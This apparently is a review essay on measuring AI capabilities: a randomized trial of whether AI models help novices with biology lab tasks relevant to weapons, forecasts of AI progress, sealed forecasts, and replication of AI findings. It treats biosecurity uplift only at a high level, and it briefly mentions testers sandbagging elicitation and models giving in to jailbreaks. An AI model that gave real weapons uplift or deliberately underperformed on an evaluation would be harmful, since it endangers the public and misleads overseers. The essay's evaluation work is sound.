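Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as the internet. In summer 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site ran a preregistered trial in Massachusetts to measure the uplift AI gives novices in laboratory skills relevant to biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

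The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. A program randomly selected who could use AI. It took its random numbers from a public government service at times the team had registered beforehand, so nobody could rerun the draw until it gave a convenient result.

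Seventy-six participants had only the internet, including search engines, textbooks and videos. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous topics turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. Nobody received instructions for the laboratory work, and the team blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask an expert.

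The five tasks were basic techniques that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The registered main outcome was completing all three "core" tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With counts this small, two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

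### What the result rules out

A rough 95% interval for the difference takes three steps:

difference = 4/77 − 5/76 ≈ −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 3.8 points

interval = −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8 ≈ −9 to +6 points

A method better suited to small counts gives a range of about −10 to +7 points. With either method, the data fit anything from a moderate disadvantage for the AI group to an advantage of six or seven points. They do not fit the effect the team had planned for, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, or the 15-point gap that a group of forecasters had expected.

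The trial is much less informative about relative changes. Hong and colleagues estimate that completion was 0.79 times as common with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI were 3%, that interval would mean AI could raise it to 7%, an increase of only four percentage points but more than double the original rate. Such an increase would hardly matter for many purposes, but it would matter a great deal if many people might attempt something catastrophic.

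This uncertainty arises because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. After seeing how rare success was, they put the power at about 36% for an effect that doubles the odds of completion, which would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an effect that triples the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, the power was 73%. The trial would therefore usually miss a doubling, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against one.

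More participants would help, but by the standard formula, a trial with 90% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% needs about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many. It might be cheaper to give people more time or to register an outcome that more of them reach.

### The secondary results

The results for the separate tasks, as Active Site summarised them, were mostly better in the AI group.

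| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells. Among all participants, it fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks in two overlapping sets of participants and did not adjust for the number of tests. The chance that at least one test would reach 0.025 by luck is roughly 10% to 18%.

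The team also divided the tasks into smaller steps. Hong and colleagues report that more people in the AI group than in the other group completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps, though Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17. These steps are not independent tests, because the same people appear in every step and anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A modest early lead can therefore show up repeatedly. When Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

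Together, these results suggest that AI helped modestly, especially with getting started. They are a good reason to register progress through the steps as the main outcome of the next trial.

Preregistration obliged Hong and colleagues to lead with the outcome they had named beforehand, which showed no significant difference and surprised many experts. Without it, they could have led with the cell result and reported that AI helps novices, or led with 21 steps out of 22. Someone who wanted to reassure the public could have chosen the DNA task.

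The team registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started. It also replaced the original statistical test with one that works better when successes are rare, and lowered the passing standard for producing the virus to a fifth of the original level because limited supplies had made the original too hard to meet. The team did all this before the analysts learned who had used AI. The analysts could see that few people were succeeding, but could not tell which group a change would help. Readers can judge the changes because the paper lists them and the earlier plan still exists.

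### Why it may understate the danger

The trial measured what novices achieved with AI, which may be less than the models could have contributed. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. A determined person with more time and practice and an expert to consult might do better.

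Other conditions made the tasks easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain equipment or materials, or to combine the steps into one project. The trial also did not include people who already have some training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who warns that the trial addressed a single scenario and cannot be the only basis for a judgement about risk.

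Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people had taken the result as evidence that novices lack hands-on skill and that no chatbot can give it to them. In the DNA assembly task, the original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen suitable materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had asked for several materials at once and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their final attempt with the right materials and a workable method, so as many as 41% of them succeeded.

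Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure. How much is uncertain, because the 29 people with a sound plan may also have been more skilled with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect newer models to give more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it comes from reading old transcripts with the result already known, and only a new trial can test it.

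### The computer-based study

In the same month as the trial's results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported large uplift. Fifty-seven novices attempted difficult computer-based biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for some problems. After statistical adjustment, they answered about 5% correctly with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI.

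The study found an odds ratio of 4.16, but its summary says that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats this. At 5% accuracy without AI, the odds of a correct answer are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. AI thus made novices roughly three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large improvement. Even the lower end of the margin of error, an odds ratio of 2.63, would raise accuracy from 5% to about 12%.

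The two studies can both be right, because they tested different claims. A person can answer a question at a computer by copying what the model writes, and four in five AI users reported getting direct answers to key questions. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them. In the laboratory, participants also had to put a correct answer into practice, notice when something had gone wrong and try again, and they had to succeed at three separate tasks.

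One of the eight test sets supports this explanation. The researchers gave all participants the scientific paper they needed for that set, and the AI group did no better than the other group (53% against 58%). AI may help most with finding information, and less once people have it. But the comparison is weak, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set and some models refused to answer.

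The design was also looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and only the other 47 were randomized. Participants necessarily knew whether they were using AI, and a few found test questions online. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a preregistration in the main text, so readers cannot tell whether the combined accuracy figure was the planned main result from the start. They did withhold most of the answers and all of the results from the staff who worked with participants. The effect was large and appeared in seven of the eight test sets, so a different analysis is unlikely to eliminate it.

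A developer could mislead people by citing either study alone. The computer-based results do not show that novices can make a pathogen, and the laboratory results leave open the possibility that AI gives novices useful knowledge.

### Trials with newer models

According to METR, companies released four new leading models during the eight-week laboratory trial, and participants received two of them partway through. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, by which time the models were out of date. METR's author therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests companies run before each release are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark cost, and the author considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

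Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small, planning-only trial. Novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, and assessors scored the plans on 14 points. The plans written with Beam scored lower.

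This result bears on the claim that releasing Beam would add little to the help people can already get from Kimi K3. It can't show that either model is safe, because both might help a great deal compared with the internet alone. With so few participants, a lower score could also be due to chance differences between the people who used each model. Reflection points out that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and says its own laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, are at an early stage.

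## Forecasts of AI capabilities recorded before the test

A forecasting tournament records what people expect a test to find, as dated probabilities, whereas a preregistration records only what the researchers plan to do. The forecasts are useful because, once a result is out, commentators can call it obvious or astonishing as it suits them, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that many will sincerely misremember what they expected.

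### How a tournament works

The organisers start by writing questions whose answers will be hard to dispute. Moore, Swift and colleagues list the questions from one geopolitical tournament, including one that opened on 1 September 2011. It was whether the six-country talks on North Korea would formally resume in 2011. Neither an informal meeting that December nor a formal one the next January would have counted.

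Forecasting questions about AI need more detailed rules for deciding the outcome. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One question asked for the best score any model would reach on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the question covered only the three easier tiers of problems and normally relied on scores from Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. If a model seemed to have been trained on the problems, the organisers could adjust or disqualify its score. If Epoch AI published no credible score, the organisers would decide the outcome with the help of at least three outside experts.

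For yes-or-no questions, organisers can use the Brier score. For a number, such as a benchmark score, forecasters often give several percentiles. A 75th percentile of 60 means that the forecaster sees a 75% chance of a result no higher than 60. A common penalty, with the percentile written as a fraction *q*, is:

penalty = *q* × (outcome − forecast), if the outcome is higher than the forecast

penalty = (1 − *q*) × (forecast − outcome), if it is lower

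If a forecaster gives 60 as the 75th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points for a result of 70 and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points for a result of 50. Forecasters therefore do best on average by giving their true estimate of the percentile.

These records don't change what a system did, but they do show how well informed people understood the technology beforehand.

### The tournament of 2022

In June 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the incentives to encourage accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others improve theirs. Forecasting closed on 31 October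 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI outcomes, all of which happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
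| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, but one unlikely result doesn't prove them wrong. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

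But the outcomes were not independent, because a single advance in language models could raise every score. If they were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, 2.3% or 8.6%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view is therefore about 65 if the outcomes were independent and about 4 if they were linked this closely. The four questions may provide little more evidence about the forecasters than one question would.

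The tournament's forecasters also had a warning in the results of an earlier group. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that this group underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, with the true scores far out in the upper tail of their predictions. Its author had evaluated those forecasts in mid-2022, around the time the tournament was starting.

The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about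 quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, but assuming no change would have failed on the AI benchmarks.

Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term catastrophe, so the scoring gives little reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried participants. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

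### Forecasts one year ahead

The 2022 participants were forecasting almost three years ahead, while the 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025 were forecasting only to the end of that year. Most of the 421 were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

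| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

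These forecasts were much better than those of 2022, although they were far too low on hacking and revenue. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, partly because errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward.

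The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was less accurate on the same benchmark, even though its members answered months later. In summer 2025 the median expert expected a score of 31% by the end of the year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The question excluded the benchmark's hardest tier. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier by September 2026, so the experts' figures for the easier tiers were almost certainly far too low.

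In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

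### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

In August 2025, while its trial with novices was still running, Active Site approached the institute about collecting predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists answered when asked what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

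| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall median forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it. The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, though the groups of forecasters were too small to rank with confidence. The virologists' medians implied that AI would make success only about 1.3 times as common, while the superforecasters' implied a doubling. The virologists' largest error was in predicting how well novices would do without AI.

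Chance could account for part of the error. Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, so that group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%, which includes the overall forecast of 12%. The equivalent range for the AI group is about 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters, at 16%, expected too many novices to finish with AI's help. However, the results of Hong and colleagues do not show whether AI can double a small chance of success.

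Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk that a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together. But they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of them may have moved towards the group.

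Forecasters then imagined that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%. They evidently saw the trial as relevant to the danger but thought that an outbreak would depend on much more than success at these tasks.

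The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 outcome, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is five or six people, compared with four in the original trial. A repeat of the same size would therefore be a poor test of the 2026 forecast, unless the true rate had risen a lot.

### Opposite errors in the same field

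Biologists underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities.

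No single correction would have fixed both errors, so the record supports neither general scepticism nor general alarm. Someone who concluded from the Olympiad that forecasters always underestimate AI might have doubled the trial forecast from 27% to 54%, making it much less accurate. If they had instead concluded from the trial that forecasters overestimate AI, they might have halved the Cybench forecast to 31%, which was less than models had already scored.

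A likely reason for the difference is that some forecasters expected high test scores to lead quickly to practical help for novices. The evidence for this is still thin, because the forecasts came from different people and covered different time horizons, and the finding that forecasters overestimated uplift comes from a single trial with nine full successes.

The AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated uplift. But OpenAI assigns this rating itself, and a company can reasonably raise a rating because it cannot rule out a danger. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged OpenAI's caution as well as its models' capabilities.

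The biosecurity survey also suggests that people may be poor at predicting how they would react to evidence. Its median expert put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had matched them by the time of the Active Site survey, yet the median estimate in that survey was again 0.3%, even though it defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. The surveys covered different groups, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the higher estimate did not become the new consensus.

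### Questions that miss their target

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. There are seven of these problems, and each carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof a year after the survey.

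The forecasters may nevertheless score well. The question resolves "yes" only if the Clay institute reports a solution, and the institute's prize rules require at least two years to pass after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. If the organisers apply the rule, the scores will measure how carefully people read the rules rather than how well they understood AI. Mayland's Brier score for 2027 will be 0.0004 (lower is better), while someone who foresaw the proof but overlooked the rule and said 90% would score 0.81.

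Small differences in wording also make forecasts hard to compare. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) counts a solution only if an AI "operating independently" produces it and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. The median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. Mayland warns that a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

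This seems to have happened with one of the panel's most prominent results. The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid", over "moderate" and "slow", as the best description in 2030, so the 23% was a forecast of a vote share rather than the probability of rapid progress.

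Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is:

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%

Another expert might think rapid progress has a 27% chance and that the panel is certain to judge it correctly. Both would answer 27%, although one considers rapid progress almost three times as likely as the other does. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error, but nobody can recover the missing probabilities from the answers. Some respondents probably also misread the question. Murphy and colleagues dropped a different question, about AI tutoring in schools, because so many people misunderstood it.

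The organisers asked about votes because votes can be counted, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. It would have been better to ask experts for both their own probability and the vote they expected. A question in the 2022 tournament has a similar problem. It depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which is easy to score but will depend partly on his standards. A question can also become impossible to score. The AI Digest's question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion had no answer because the company removed the category.

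*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists framing, anchoring and the selection of respondents as weaknesses of surveys, and suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly can help separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel has begun to do this. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 5 to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so new respondents can't have caused the rise.

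### Sealing forecasts before an evaluation

An AI developer could collect forecasts of its own evaluations. Before testing a new model on 100 hacking tasks, for example, it would register the setup and marking rules, using a form like Vaccaro's. It would then ask some of its staff, outside specialists and experienced forecasters for a median and an 80% range for the number of tasks the model will complete. It should also record the previous model's score and a simple extension of the trend, since individuals in the 2022 tournament could not beat methods like these.

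Forecasters should also state what they would conclude from different results. For example, they might say how likely the model would be to help a criminal break into a hospital's network if it completed 10, 40 or 80 of the tasks. METR and the institute tried this with eight experts and ten superforecasters, asking how likely AI progress was to speed up at least threefold before 2029. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so that result would remove most of the disagreement. If AI beat people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, the forecasts would change little, because many forecasters already expected it. The sample was tiny, but a developer could use the same method to find out beforehand whether an evaluation would change anyone's mind.

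The developer would put all the forecasts in one file and, before the test, publish the file's hash, the number of forecasters and the date it will release the file. The file also needs a long random string. Otherwise, if it held only a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could compute the 101 possible hashes and find the match. Keeping the forecasts secret until the release date prevents testers from learning what result their colleagues expect, and avoids publicising a dangerous ability before safeguards are ready.

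As with private preregistrations, the developer could still seal several contradictory files and open only the best one, or none. An outside body should therefore hold a copy, accept only one file for each evaluation, and release it on the agreed date whatever the result.

Suppose the staff's median forecast is 20 tasks, with a range from 10 to 30, and the model completes 60. The developer would have badly misjudged its own model, and readers should put less trust in its assurances about abilities that nobody has tested. A long run of accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust those assurances more. The developer would have to disclose any early results the forecasters had seen, because predicting a score is easy after watching a trial run. The forecasters also should not run the evaluation, since a tester who has predicted a low score could make the prediction come true by putting little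 effort into elicitation.

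## Repeating and independently checking results

Preregistration and sealed forecasts make it harder to adjust a test to suit its result, but somebody has to repeat the work to find out whether a second test would come out the same way. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. Reproducing a result means running the same analysis on the same data. Testing its robustness means analysing the same data in other reasonable ways. Replicating it means asking the same question with new data.

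Suppose a company reports that its model solved 62 of 100 tasks. An outsider could reproduce the score by running the company's marking program on the saved answers, or test its robustness by marking those answers under a stricter but still reasonable rule. To replicate the result, the outsider would have to run the model again, preferably on 100 new tasks. AISLE's response to the Mythos showcase doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because AISLE used other models and at first gave them only the relevant code.

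*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies of a language model trained for research on ageing, includes a typical robustness check. The researchers reanalysed one set of results in ten ways. Nine left the verdicts on the main hypotheses unchanged. The tenth, a stricter marking rule, reversed one of 13 verdicts, on a claim about the exam MMLU-Pro.

### Replication in the social sciences

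Much of the present concern about replication goes back to a psychology project published in 2015. Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 published studies and matched the original results only 39% of the time (The New York Times, 2026). A much larger project, SCORE, published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded it, and 865 researchers took part. They drew their sample from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018.

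| Check | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Repeated the original analysis for 143 papers | 74% matched at least approximately, and 54% precisely |
| Robustness | Gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five analysts | 74% of the new analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size |
| Replicability | Tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data | 55.1% of claims and 49.3% of papers replicated |

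How often the SCORE team could reproduce a paper's results depended heavily on what the original researchers had shared. The team's results matched the original ones at least approximately for 91% of papers with both data and code available, and for 38% of papers whose dataset the team had to rebuild from public sources. Some of the failures in the second group may be due to mistakes in the rebuilding. Of 600 papers the team looked at, only 24% had data available.

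Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*) preregistered each replication, had other researchers review the plan, and used the original materials where they could. The samples were large, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. Even so, replications of only 151 of the 274 claims produced a statistically significant result with the original pattern. The rate is lower when each paper counts once, because some papers contributed several claims. In about a tenth of the papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

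These figures use the most common definition of success. Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve others, and the success rate for papers ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose, for example, that an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25 and a repeat with 545 people finds 0.10, which are the median figures in SCORE. The margin of error for the repeat runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. This range excludes zero, so the repeat succeeds under the usual definition. It also excludes 0.25, so the repeat fails under the strictest definition, which requires the original effect to lie inside the new margin. The most generous definition pools the two studies, giving a correlation of about 0.14 that is clearly above zero. The repeat therefore succeeds under that definition too, but the pooled result is not an independent check because it includes the original data.

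A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because SCORE selected only positive results. The best of 27 leaderboard scores tends to fall on a retest for the same reason.

Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication does not prove the original claim false. The new result may be due to bad luck, a mistake, or a difference between the studies that nobody recognised as important. A successful replication does not prove a claim true either, since both studies may share a faulty measure, such as a marking program that accepts wrong answers.

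SCORE also asked people to predict which claims would replicate. A group that discussed the claims in a structured way was right 76% of the time, and a group that bet on them in a market was right 78% of the time. Anyone who gave the same answer for every claim would have been right about half the time. Both percentages slightly overstate accuracy, because each comes from whichever scoring method performed best. None of the project's three automated systems was consistently effective, though Nosek told The New York Times that the machines were picking up "some kind of signal". The project began in 2019, so the systems' results are weak evidence about what a leading model of late 2026 could do. Forecasts that are wrong about a quarter of the time could help outsiders decide which AI claims to check first, but they could not replace the checks.

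### Why these rates don't carry over to AI

SCORE's failure rate of about half does not necessarily apply to claims about AI, because SCORE covered positive statistical findings about people. The AI literature also includes other kinds of results, such as computer-checked proofs, which will pass every time someone rechecks them. The papers SCORE covered are also old, and many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data. It is uncertain how much such reforms help, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a prominent paper that credited them with high replication rates.

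Some AI claims have no experiment behind them to repeat. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines the reports that developers published with 40 open-weight language models. Twenty-eight of the reports contain a total of 73 claims that a new feature of the design or training was an advance. For 34 of the claims (47%), the developers offered no comparison, and for another 20, the comparison also changed other things. These features may still work, but an outsider would have to run the first proper experiment. In 2021, a group led by Narang ran such experiments on many proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. The group held everything else constant and found that most of the changes did not improve performance.

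Failed replications in AI can also be hard to publish. The New York Times reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recently tried to replicate an AI paper's results and could not, and that a journal rejected her work for lack of novelty. A replication rate calculated from published papers would therefore probably be too high.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. If a model solves a task 80% of the time, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even though the model has not changed. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of four OpenAI models on 41 data-science questions in spring 2025 and concludes that a single run is an unreliable basis for judging a model, though it does not claim that newer models are equally unstable. One failed attempt to repeat a single success is therefore weak evidence against a claim, and a useful replication compares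 success rates over many runs.

Sometimes a result can't be replicated because the model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports measurements taken from 15 models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of those models were unavailable, and nobody can repeat their measurements unless the developers restore them. The researchers could still reproduce several of their analyses because they had saved 293 raw outputs. They say half the paper would have been impossible to check if they had kept only summary tables.

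*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a good way to replicate a study before its models are shut down. The earlier study used three OpenAI models to look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The models found many real flaws but also raised many false alarms. OpenAI was due to shut them down in 2026. The replication first reruns the original models with the same prompts, data and measures, then tests models from other families. If the rerun matches the original results but the other models' results differ, the original finding was probably sound but specific to those models. Without the rerun, researchers could not tell whether the difference came from the change of models or from an error in the original study.

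*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that developers update most major models continuously, so even the original team may not be able to repeat an experiment. Many models also carry summaries from one chat to the next, so the transcript of a single chat may not show help the model received earlier.

Outsiders can measure how often models change in this way. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the blogger NinjaHawk (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, all of which it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Its accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. Neither change met the threshold that NinjaHawk had registered. The final figure is compatible with a change between a fall of about five points and a rise of about two, so the test rules out a large decline on these questions but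 not a small one.

### False findings and outdated ones

Tyner and colleagues raise the question of what counts as a replication. If a 2009 study of American political behaviour used President Obama as an example, should a repeat today use Obama or the current president? The same question comes up whenever a new AI model replaces an old one. Researchers can test the old model to check whether the original finding was true, or test the new model to see whether it is true now.

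In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still hold. For each finding, they ran the same test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. They call a finding expired if its value is 0.2 or less.

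| Verdict | Number of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly findings about preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own work when acting as judges, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

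In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invented them. Calling the finding "expired" is generous, because the label applies once the rate falls to a fifth of the original. Here that is 11%, so models could still invent one reference in ten, which would be far too many for a lawyer.

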